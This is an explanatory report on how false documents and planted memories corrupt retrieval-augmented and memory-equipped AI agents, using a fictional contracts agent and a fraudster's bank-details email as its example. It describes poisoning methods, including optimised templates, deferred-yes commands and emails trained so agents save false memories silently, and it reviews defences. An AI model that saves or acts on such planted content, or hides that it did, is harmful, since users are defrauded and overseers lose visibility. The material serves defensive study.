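A hostile document can also do harm by giving false information. Suppose the haulage agreement requires 90 days' notice, and the supplier, wanting the firm to miss the deadline, sends a helpful-looking summary that gives the notice period as 30 days. If the contracts manager asks how much notice to give, and the agent answers from the summary instead of the signed agreement, she will write too late and the contract will renew for another year. A false note about new bank details could divert the supplier's payments in the same way.

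An injection classifier has nothing to detect here, because the text contains only a statement, with no instructions. The attack also works without an outgoing channel, so an agent that cannot leak files is still vulnerable.

For the attack to work, the search has to return the planted text, and the model has to prefer it to any genuine passages that contradict it. Zou, Geng and colleagues designed an attack to meet both conditions in their 2024 paper *PoisonedRAG*. They took questions from public collections, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five short texts per question to a database of millions of texts. Each text had one part for each condition. In the simplest version, the first part was the question itself, since few passages match a query more closely than its own wording. The second was a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that supported the wrong answer.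 The researchers checked whether this passage alone led a model to the wrong answer, and generated another if it did not. They needed no access to the model that performed the search.

When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions on a database of about 2.7 million texts, and to 99% and 91% on two other collections. The texts planted for one question made up only about one in 540,000 of the first database. The share of poisoned text in an index is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker needs only enough texts to take the few places in the search results for one question.

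These results are now mainly of historical interest. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and the search in the main experiments returned only five passages, so the attacker's five texts could make up all the results. OpenAI's search tool supplies up to 20 passages by default, and five planted texts would be a quarter of those. Returning more passages weakens the attack, but it still succeeded on 41% of the questions in one collection when Zou and colleagues let the search return 50.

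Later attacks needed less text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants only one text for each question, yet outperforms earlier methods. In one version, the text calls the correct answer outdated and presents the false one as the latest information, so the model may discount any passage that contradicts it. Such a claim would look normal in a company's files, because prices, contacts and contract terms do change.

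*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question collections and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard collections but much less well on the expanded ones, so high success rates may depend partly on how little genuine text competes with the planted text. The defences did not protect reliably against the attacks, and agents that use retrieval were also vulnerable.

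### How far the laboratory results apply to a company

The strongest reason to expect lower success rates in practice is that an outsider cannot add text to most of a company's folders, whereas the laboratory attacker can write directly to the database. For the contracts agent, however, anyone who knows the shared inbox's address can email it, and one email can appear in the searches of all 40 users. A false document that an employee saves in an ordinary folder reaches only colleagues who can open it, about 13 of the agent's users on average.

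Permission filters can also help the attacker by hiding documents that contradict the hostile one. If the manager can open the correspondence with the haulage company but not the folder of signed agreements, the supplier's summary may be the only passage about the notice period that her search can return. Without the filters, the search would have returned the real clause to the model too. The firm should not loosen its access lists for this reason, but it should make sure that people who rely on a contract's terms can open the contract.

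Company facts also tend to have fewer sources than the facts in public question collections. Dozens of web pages may give the date of a battle, and a model may have learned it in training. The haulage notice period appears only in one signed agreement and perhaps a copy or two, and nothing in a model's training contradicts the supplier's figure of 30 days. A newer model might detect a contradiction between two passages, but only if the search returns both.

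Unlike the laboratory attacker, a supplier does not know the exact question in advance, but can guess that somebody will ask about notice, price or payment. The guess does not have to match the wording exactly, because retrieval by meaning is designed to match different wordings, and PoisonedRAG still succeeded on most questions after a defence had reworded them.

The EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks on Copilot showed that an outsider's email can enter the model's input during ordinary requests, even on a commercial system that enforces its users' permissions. There is much less real-world evidence that a false statement, once retrieved, will corrupt the answer, because those attacks used instructions and the success rates for false statements come from public question sets. It would be a mistake to use the 97% success rate in a risk assessment for the contracts agent, or to assume that the rate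 is close to zero. The danger is greatest for facts that have only one genuine source and that an outsider has a motive to misstate.

### Defences against false content

One defence is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a few planted passages can't dominate. Xiang and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, RobustRAG, in 2024. With 20 passages, it needs about 20 runs of the model for each question. It also depends on genuine passages being in the majority, which suits a public encyclopaedia better than a contract store, where three planted summaries would override one signed agreement. The method also does worse on questions whose answer is spread over several passages, because no single passage contains enough to answer them.

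Ranking sources by authority suits the contracts agent better. Ordinary software can label each passage with its source, using the sender's address or the folder it came from. For questions about contract terms, the agent can then search the signed agreements first and treat correspondence as secondary. It may give too little weight to a genuine change that the supplier announced by email, so it should show the manager both versions when they conflict. If an employee saves the supplier's summary in the contracts folder, software that checks only the folder will mislabel it as the firm's own record.

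Citations help only if someone opens the cited documents, because an answer that cites the planted summary looks as well supported as one that cites the contract. A busy manager may not open either. The firm can accept that risk for routine questions, but one wrong answer about bank details or a notice deadline can cost a year's fees. In those cases, someone should check the signed agreement or call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

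## How a single document can plant a lasting false memory

A false document in the index can mislead the contracts agent only when a search returns it. Once the agent copies the false statement into its persistent memory, deleting the document no longer helps. The memory entry looks like something the agent learned about the firm, with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

Suppose a fraudster posing as the haulage supplier emails the shared inbox to say the supplier has a new bank account. The agent reads the email on Monday while summarising the inbox and saves the account number. Three weeks later, the contracts manager asks it to tell the finance department where to send the renewal fee, and the agent sends them the fraudster's account number. The fraudster needed only one email and did not have to know when anyone would ask.

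### Written, recalled and acted on

For this to work, the agent has to write the false entry to memory, recall it in a later session, and act on it without checking. The chance of success is the product of the three stages:

P(success) = P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(acted on, if recalled)

If the agent saves 40% of false entries to memory, recalls half of those when they matter and acts on half of what it recalls, the attack works 10% of the time. A study that measured only how often the agent saves false entries would report a 40% success rate.

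Early research assumed that attackers could write to an agent's memory more easily than is realistic. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, requires the attacker to edit the stored data directly. MINJA, from 2025, requires only conversation with the agent, but over several turns. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes both as a poor match for an attacker who can only supply a document. At the example firm, an administrator or an intruder already inside the memory store could use AgentPoison. MINJA is more plausible if the 40 users share one memory, because any of them could then plant an entry that affects the others.

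SpAIware, an attack that security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on ChatGPT in 2024, was closer to an outsider's attack. Hostile text planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the same combination of lasting memory and data theft in the workplace version of Copilot. Microsoft has since patched the flaws.

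### Four ways an agent writes to memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent saves something, and an outsider can exploit each of them.

The most direct way to plant a false memory is with an instruction. A user can tell the agent to remember something, but the model can't reliably distinguish the user's words from text in an email, so a command in the email can have the same effect. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks the agent a question about an outside source that also contains an unrelated rule. If the agent saves the rule, it later adds the attacker's account as a guest to every calendar event it creates, which reveals the event's details.

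In a variation of this attack, the fraudster's email might tell the agent to record the new account if the user says yes. The agent summarises the email and asks the manager a routine question. When she says yes, the agent saves the account as though she had approved it.

Many agents also have a standing policy in the system prompt, such as to save anything relevant or important. The email then needs no command, because the policy already covers a plain statement that the supplier has changed banks. The fraudster could also present the change as a record of past work, for instance by writing that the firm's last payment went to the new account without difficulty. The agent may store that as its own experience and send the next payment there too.

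An attacker can also exploit the summary that an agent saves when its context window fills up or the session ends. The summary usually doesn't separate the user's text from an outsider's. Repeating a false claim in an email, its signature and its attachment can make the claim seem important. An attacker can also lengthen a document so that the context window fills up while the false claim is still in it.

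Some agents save a finished task as a procedure to reuse. If a file the agent used contains a hostile step, such as confirming bank details at a web address a fraudster controls, the agent may save that step along with the legitimate ones. HERMES, an open-source agent that works this way, also revises its procedures after using them and treats a step as sound if it ran without an error. A payment to the wrong account produces no error message, so each use would further entrench the hostile step.

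Typical agents have no check between the model's decision to save something and the save itself.

### MPBench: two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues measured these attacks with MPBench, a June 2026 benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each of five attack classes and 240 for hostile procedures. The tasks involve email, files, calendars, Slack, web pages, code and saved skills. The researchers ran the cases on HERMES and on OpenClaw, another open-source agent, using GPT-OSS-120B as the model for both.

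In each case, the agent carried out an ordinary task that included the hostile text. The researchers then searched its memory for the planted content, using another model to judge whether an entry had the same meaning. In a new session, they made a related request and checked whether the agent's answer or action followed the planted entry. This last measure combines recall and action. It counts only cases in which the agent had saved the entry, so multiplying it by the saving rate gives the success rate for the whole attack.

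| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: then followed | OpenClaw: whole attack | HERMES: saved | HERMES: then followed | HERMES: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim, saved in a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
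| Fake record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Hostile step in a saved procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

The last attack does not apply to OpenClaw, which does not save procedures in this way. For explicit commands, the calculation gives about 8% on OpenClaw (0.1825 × 0.4423) and about 37% on HERMES (0.4267 × 0.8633).

The model was the same, so the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES has a much more permissive policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters, about a page of text. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. In these tests, OpenClaw recalled an entry only when the model ran a memory search. This explains why OpenClaw saved commands that wait for a "yes" in 68% of cases but followed them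 in only 14% of the cases where it had saved them.

The fraudster's email about a new bank account most resembles the plausible false fact, an attack that succeeded more than 50 times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw. For someone choosing an agent, what it saves unprompted and whether it loads its memory automatically may matter more than which model it uses. However, an agent with a cautious design also forgets useful things, such as the supplier's refusal of 60-day terms.

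The percentages are less dependable than the comparison. Dash and colleagues tested one model. For email, Slack and web pages, they placed the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the email with a tool and might get no such warning. Another model produced the attack texts by filling in templates, and they were not tuned against the two agents. Both choices could understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. However, the follow-up request always concerned the subject of the planted entry, which favours the attacker.

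### Why injection detectors miss false memories

A firm may already use a prompt-injection detector to block such emails before the agent reads them. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors on the hostile texts and on harmless ones. The table separates attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, from those that look like ordinary facts, records or procedures.

| Detector | Attacks caught | With a recognisable pattern | Resembling ordinary text | Harmless texts flagged |
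|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1.0% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it caught attacks. PromptArmor did best, with a model of 70 billion parameters behind it, compared with 86 million for PIGuard, yet it still missed more than half of the attacks that resembled ordinary text. (Even its 1% of false alarms would mean work for whoever reviews them in a busy agent.)

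Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for those resembling ordinary text from 18% to 47%, but it caught slightly fewer of the other attacks and flagged 5% of harmless texts. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. The bank example supports this conclusion, because only the supplier's real account number would reveal the fraud, and the email does not contain it.

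### How a planted memory spreads and fades

MPBench ends after one follow-up request, whereas a real agent keeps working and writing new memory entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each sequence had 3 to 60 tasks, each in a separate session. In 93 sequences all the tasks came from a single area, in 31 they were mixed, and another 31 repeated the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

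The attacker adds hostile text to the result of a single tool call, normally in the first session. The text is meant to make the agent take a specific action, such as transferring $10 to a given account or sending a given email. The researchers measured how often the text entered memory, how often the agent retrieved it, and what share of later tasks included the hostile action. They also measured the share of runs in which the action occurred at least once after the first session.

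They compared five memory systems, all using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. A-MEM keeps linked notes on each session, Graphiti keeps a network of people, things and relations, and Mem0 keeps a list of extracted facts. Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from. Letta has several layers of memory, including a core that the agent sees in every session. The table shows the share of later tasks affected before the slash and the share of runs after it.

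| Memory system | Ordinary attack, one area | Optimised attack, one area | Mixed tasks, empty memory | Mixed tasks, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% / 46% | 44% / 71% | 8.2% / 47% | 4.7% / 31% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% / 25% | 9.3% / 30% | 2.7% / 25% | 1.5% / 13% |
| Letta | 15% / 17% | 46% / 51% | 14% / 38% | 0% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% / 15% | 21% / 40% | 6.4% / 32% | 2.6% / 22% |
| Memora | 20% / 39% | 30% / 67% | 8.4% / 60% | 5.3% / 45% |

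Storing the hostile text did not guarantee that the agent would see it again. Graphiti stored some version of it in 98% of the ordinary attacks but retrieved it for only 33% of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the full text of the session, but its search returned only short statements of fact, which left out the instruction. Mem0 stored the hostile text less often, because its fact extraction dropped it in about 39% of runs. Even when the text reached the agent, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of cases, or 14% with Mem0.

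For the optimised attacks, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeatedly rewrote the text. It was given a description of the memory system and tested each version on invented tasks. The results showed whether the text had failed to enter memory, to be retrieved later or to influence the agent. An attacker could do this with open-source memory software, but would have to guess more about a commercial product with a secret design.

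Optimisation helped most where the agent had been retrieving the text without obeying it. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved the text rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those retrievals in which it obeyed the text rose from 24% to 64%. The agent also became more likely to carry out the hostile action on a later task (46%) than in the session where it first read the text (26%), so a reviewer who watched only the first session would underestimate the danger.

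The hostile text also spread to new entries. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record looks like a precedent. With A-MEM, entries that the agent wrote or altered after the first session contributed to 40% of the retrievals of hostile text in the ordinary attack and 63% in the optimised one. If the contracts agent has already emailed the false account number to finance, its memory may contain both the original entry and a note of that email. Deleting only the original entry would then leave the fraudster's number in memory, which complicates the rules on what the agent must delete.

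The attack is weaker when the agent's memory already holds a long, harmless history. To test this, the researchers first loaded an average of 48 conversations, with about 500 messages. The hostile text still entered memory about as often, but it competed with more entries at recall. Memora retrieved it for 44% of later tasks, down from 74%. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and it never acted on the text, possibly because the existing entries affected what it promoted to its core memory. A newly installed agent with an empty memory is therefore probably at greater risk than one that has run for a year, although the older agent may keep a false entry that a later request matches.

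### Why 5% of tasks can mean 45% of runs

With the long history, Memora's agent performed the hostile action in 5.32% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.16% of runs. The researchers ran 31 sequences with each of four hostile aims, for a total of 124 runs. These runs included 2,596 tasks after the first session, or about 21 per run. The agent performed the hostile action in about 138 of those tasks, spread across 56 runs, an average of about 2.5 tasks per affected run.

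If those 138 actions had been spread randomly across the tasks, nearly 60% of the runs would have had at least one. The actual share was lower because some runs had several. For the contracts agent, the rate per run is more useful, because the fraudster needs only one payment to go to the wrong account. The rate per task better indicates how hard the problem is to notice, since a user who checked 10 random tasks at this rate would have a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong.

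All these rates apply only when the agent reads the hostile text, because Yang and colleagues put it in the result of a tool call that the agent made for its task. The rates don't account for the chance that the agent never opens the fraudster's email.

### Sleeper memories

In a May 2026 study, Pulipaka and colleagues found that some assistants saved nearly every false memory an attacker tried to plant. The attacker adds hostile text to an outside document, such as a news article or a legal filing, and the user then asks the assistant about that document. The researchers call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They built one reusable template that could carry many different false memories, using one model to propose versions of it and another to explain why each had failed.

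With this template, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about a user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. When a simpler, handmade attack hid the claim in a fake user review, the same model saved 4.2%. False memories meant to change an agent's actions were harder to plant, and GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64% of the false memories about users and 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions.

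The 99.8% covers one of the three stages. When a separate model chose which memories to recall, and the later request concerned the same subject, the combined rates for GPT-5.5 on memories about actions were:

0.79 × 0.987 × 0.833 ≈ 65%

The saving rate is lower here because this calculation uses only 100 of the cases. For false preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved all 100, but the whole attack succeeded in 58%. Across the five models in this comparison, the whole attack succeeded on related requests in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and beliefs and 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated requests, it never succeeded in more than 5% of cases. A false bank account would therefore mainly affect requests about that supplier's payments, which are the requests the fraudster is targeting.

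The method of recall can remove that limit. When the researchers used vector search to retrieve the five closest memories, it returned memories about actions for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. A model that selected memories by relevance returned them for 13% to 19%. The vector search had no minimum score, so it always returned five memories, and the store held only 40 to 60. In a larger store, a planted entry would compete with more memories.

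Some products use a separate model to read each conversation afterwards and select what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues gave five such models the same conversations. Each model received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the hostile text had to affect the reply before it could affect memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved the false memory in 64% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24%. Vendors tend to use a cheap model for this job, and a reviewer who asks only about the main model could overlook this second one.

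The researchers also took attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This is good evidence that the attack works on real products. However, because the researchers used only attacks that had already worked, the results don't show how often a new attempt would succeed, and attacks on Claude succeeded far less often in the laboratory.

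In about 42% of the cases where Claude saved no false preference or belief, it openly refused, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. Most other models usually ignored the instruction without mentioning it. A user who isn't told about the instruction has no reason to warn colleagues or remove the document, which may later reach a weaker agent.

### MemGhost: a single email to an unattended agent

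In a sleeper attack, a user gives the assistant a document. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker closer to a fraudster's position, who sends one email and gets no response from the agent, so cannot adjust the wording. The method, MemGhost, trains a small language model beforehand on a local imitation of an agent. The model scores higher when the imitation agent saves the false memory without telling the user.

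The researchers put the email in an inbox with harmless messages on a real mail server. They counted a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply gave no hint of this, and a later session showed the effect. They built 108 cases and kept 56 for the final test. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75% and 48% when a user asked the agent to check the mail. Five handmade attacks never succeeded on either agent.

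The 87.5% success rate on OpenClaw is far above the 8% for explicit commands in MPBench. The emails came from a trained attacker and the models differed, but the location of the false entry probably matters too. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw loads certain memory files into every session, and their training rewarded emails that got the false memory into one of those files. MPBench's account of OpenClaw covers only memory that the model has to search for. The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases when the researchers replaced those files with Mem0, so it did not depend on them.

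The test favours the attacker in two ways. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept only the 108 in which a false memory, placed directly in OpenClaw's store, changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. If the attack would have failed in all 92 discarded cases, a success rate of 87.5% in the remaining 108 would fall to about 47% across the original 200. The researchers also started with the email already in the inbox, without modelling a spam filter. A filter would stop some attacks, but it would probably let through an email from a supplier's compromised account.

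When the user asked the agent to check the mail and report what it had checked and done, the agent's report exposed most attacks, and full success on OpenClaw fell from 75% to under 2%. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48%. The report helps only if the manager reads it and removes the entry. If the agent processes the shared inbox overnight, there is no such conversation for her to read.

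### Evidence from real products

Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes three flaws in Copilot, one of which let an outsider write to its permanent memory. *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026) identifies the product as Copilot Personal, the consumer version. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing an attacker's instructions, it could save those instructions to its permanent memory. Another flaw let a link run a prompt as soon as the user opened it, and the third let Copilot send data from connected services such as Gmail to an outside server.

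Varonis writes that the planted memory survived password changes, ended sessions and re-registration of the device. The usual response to a compromised account, changing the password and signing out everywhere, would therefore have left the attacker's instructions in place. UNU notes that a user can clear the entries by hand in the memory settings, so Varonis's phrase "persisting forever" is an exaggeration.

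According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed them in August 2026. Microsoft rated their severity 8.8 out of 10, and Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

However, companies have tried to plant memories for commercial gain. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requests a summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

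Microsoft's figures are the best evidence that anyone outside research uses the technique. They count attempts, so they do not show how many assistants saved the instruction or how many purchases it influenced. Biasing a recommendation is also a milder aim than theft, although it could cost the example firm a lot of money if its agent helped to choose a haulage supplier.

Software can at least label the fraudster's email as outside text, but the button's instruction arrives as a prompt from the manager herself, because she clicked the link while signed in. If the contracts agent accepted prompts from links, an instruction sent this way to remember a false bank account would look like her own request.

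## Deciding what the agent may store, recall and must delete

The fraudster's bank account details persist beyond the email only if the contracts agent saves them. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent no persistent memory, so it should first work out how useful that memory would be.

### Whether to keep a memory at all

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent without memory and with five different memory systems. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about earlier conversations, the agent answered 7% of questions correctly without memory and between 51% and 73% with it. Memory barely helped when the agent could only reuse experience from earlier tasks, with the best system scoring 81.8% against 80.4% for no memory. Without memory, the contracts agent would probably lose less than the LongMemEval figures suggest, because it can look up most of what it needs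 in the document store again. It would lose what exists only in conversation, such as the format a user prefers or the reason she rejected a clause.

Memory also made the agent leak more personal details. Goel and colleagues gave it 729 messages to write, each with some stored personal details that suited the recipient and some that didn't. Without memory, it wrote a helpful message that leaked nothing in 33% of cases. With each of five memory systems, it wrote helpful messages far more often, but so many of them leaked details that only 23% to 31% of all messages were both helpful and free of leaks. Adding a rule that withheld sensitive memories unless the task clearly needed them raised one system's share from 31% to 46%.

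A compromise is to save only what a user approves. The agent then saves nothing while it works unattended, and users have to answer its requests. If it proposed three entries a day to each of its 40 users, many would soon approve them without reading. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, supports approval but leaves it off by default. HEAMS lists approval as a desirable feature but has no test for it, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

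A "yes" in the chat is not enough to approve a memory, because an attacker can get the agent to ask a harmless-looking question first. Ordinary software should show the exact text to be saved and its origin, for example "New bank account for the haulage supplier, from an outside email received today". The manager would then have a reason to phone the supplier. For the contracts agent, a sensible start is to save only what the user approves, and to save nothing in runs triggered by an incoming email.

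### What to record with each entry

Suppose the haulage agreement renews on 1 March 2027 unless the firm gives 90 days' notice. An entry about it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | The haulage agreement renews on 1 March 2027. The firm must give notice by 1 December 2026. |
| Source | Signed agreement, version 2, clause 14, with the document's permanent identifier |
| Author of the source | The firm's legal department and the supplier |
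| Who caused the write | The contracts manager, who approved the text on 14 September 2026 |
| Written by | The contracts agent, with the model version |
| Sensitivity | Confidential, copied from the agreement |
| Permitted readers | Users who can currently open the agreement |
| Expiry | 1 December 2026 |
| Derived from this entry | Identifiers of any later summaries or procedures that used it |

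Microsoft recommends labelling every memory entry with its source, identity, time and model version. Recording the entry's sensitivity, who may read it and which other entries were derived from it also helps later, when someone loses access or asks for deletion. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should fill in every field except the content, because a model that has read a hostile email might label the email as a signed agreement.

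An entry's provenance can be accurate and still mislead. If the parties sign version 3 in October with a notice period of 120 days, the entry's link to version 2 is still correct, but its content is out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) finds that an agent misses such a correction unless it uses a lookup on that entry. The software should therefore check both that the source exists and whether there is a newer version.

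When the agent summarises its notes, the summary should carry the lowest trust level of any of its sources, so that the fraudster's claim can't pass as the agent's own work. Digitally signing each entry doesn't replace this rule because, as *SMSR* (2026) points out, an attacker who gets the agent to write a false entry also gets the agent's valid signature on it.

### Checks before saving

Microsoft advises checking that the user meant the agent to save the information, and blocking content such as passwords, API keys, payment data and government identity numbers. It also says the agent must not infer sensitive attributes such as health or religion, and may save them only if the user states them explicitly. These rules don't stop the agent from saving a false statement about something ordinary.

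*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested stricter rules against hostile emails and calendar invitations, using 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models. Without a defence, the agents saved the hostile content in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%.

One of their three policies has a model score each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on its origin (o), trustworthiness (r), type (t) and usefulness for future tasks (u). Software then calculates:

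usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The agent saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The fraudster's email would probably score 1 for future use, 0 for trustworthiness, 0.1 for type because it contains contact details, and 0.2 for origin because it comes from an untrusted sender. That would give it a usefulness of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 0.08, so the agent would save the false account. The formula is based on the assumption that instructions do the harm, and any plain fact or contact detail passes the vulnerability test, whoever sent it. This helps explain why the policy still let through at least 70% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

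The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects outright any entry that seems able to redirect messages, leak information or allow unauthorised actions, and a second model checks for signs that the email manipulated the first model. This policy let through 15% of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that applied the checklist poorly. When Torres and colleagues also screened memories at recall, the whole attack succeeded in under 12% of cases with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

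Usefulness fell only slightly. On one memory system, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by at most 0.04, though the loss was larger for an agent that stores past action plans. The usefulness test covered an invented working week with 32 events, which is short for a memory meant to last years. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, so a fraudster who did could probably do better than 12%.

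Screening only an entry's wording works much less well. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory product made by the author's own company. The product's filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test but rejected none of 360 plainly worded false statements. Those statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut correct answers from 85% to 30%. The strict checklist does better because it covers who sent the information and what it could change. It would also reject a supplier's genuine change of bank account, which is acceptable if the finance department confirms such changes by phone anyway.

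The security non-profit OWASP offers a free filter, Agent Memory Guard, which looks for injection phrases, passwords, personal data, abnormal size and tampering with protected entries. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that it caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. With so few samples, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. Two of the three missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the filter's pattern allowed. The project has planned but not yet run tests against attackers who know the filter's rules, and there seems to be no independent test. The filter can keep many credentials out of memory, but it would miss the fraudster's email, which contains nothing it looks for.

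### Checks at recall

Some false entries will get past any check made when memories are saved, so Microsoft recommends treating a recalled memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth". Software should recheck the memory's relevance, age and content, and never let it override safety controls or the firm's standing instructions.

Goel and colleagues compared screening memories before saving with screening them at recall, by placing poisoned entries in an agent's memory and asking related questions. Without screening, the agent resisted 40% of 360 attacks. Screening before saving raised this to 85%, screening at recall to 82%, and both together to 89%. The small gain from combining them suggests that the two checks miss many of the same attacks, perhaps because a language model makes both judgements.

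The checks can also block legitimate memories when nobody is attacking. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues gave a memory system rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information". It blocked at least 84% of the forbidden facts but also lost about 16% of the permitted ones. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. The recall screen dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but each question drew on ten memories, so it withheld at least one from 15% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason for dropping only two of them. The screen received each memory as a short string, without the question or the original conversation, which makes it hard to judge the memory sensibly.

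Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the uncertainty of up to 4.6 percentage points means there could still be one. Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. For the contracts agent, omitting a notice deadline would matter more than omitting a detail in casual conversation, so the agent should tell the user when it has withheld an entry.

Software can also rank memories by provenance, so that trusted sources come first. The product that Karunanidhi tested adds a weighted trust score to the similarity score. Internal entries score 0.7 for trust and untrusted ones score 0, so an untrusted entry comes out ahead if its advantage in similarity exceeds:

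0.7 × weight of trust / weight of similarity

With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.175. The false statements reused the questions' wording and gained 0.32, so the ranking made almost no difference. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.54, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 48%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the same setting hid all of them and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Much of what the contracts agent needs comes from suppliers, so this setting would stop it from recalling their genuine phone numbers and delivery dates. Karunanidhi instead suggests limiting how many recalled entries may be untrusted, for example to 3 out of 15, but has not built or tested this.

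*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a second memory used only for security. One component records anything suspicious during a task, and another checks those notes before each action. This helps with attacks built from harmless-looking steps, such as finding a confidential file, looking up an outsider's address and sending an email. The success rate of such attacks fell from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 17 of 18 harmless tasks (94.4%), though this is a small sample. When hostile instructions kept appearing in outside text, the attack success rate fell to zero with no loss of usefulness.

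Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their claims, so shadow memory can't replace checks on what the agent saves and recalls. When a strong attacking agent could read the security notes, it succeeded in 25% of cases by supplying innocent explanations that nothing in the record contradicted. A fraudster's letter about a supplier's new bank would be an explanation of this kind.

### Who shares the memory

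A memory that all 40 users share can reveal a restricted contract's prices to a colleague who isn't allowed to see them, even without an attacker. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites research in which harmless use alone caused leaks between users.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how well one shared memory kept agents from reading entries outside their permitted scope. In 164 searches for such entries, the memory returned the forbidden entry 44% of the time. It also failed to return a permitted entry in 14% of 28 searches. An agent with the organisation's general key could fetch all 164 forbidden entries directly if it knew their identifiers. None of the 80 attempts to cross between separate fleets of agents caused a leak, which suggests that the software enforced the boundaries between fleets but not the finer ones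 within them. A firm that relies on labels such as "legal team only" should test them from another team's account.

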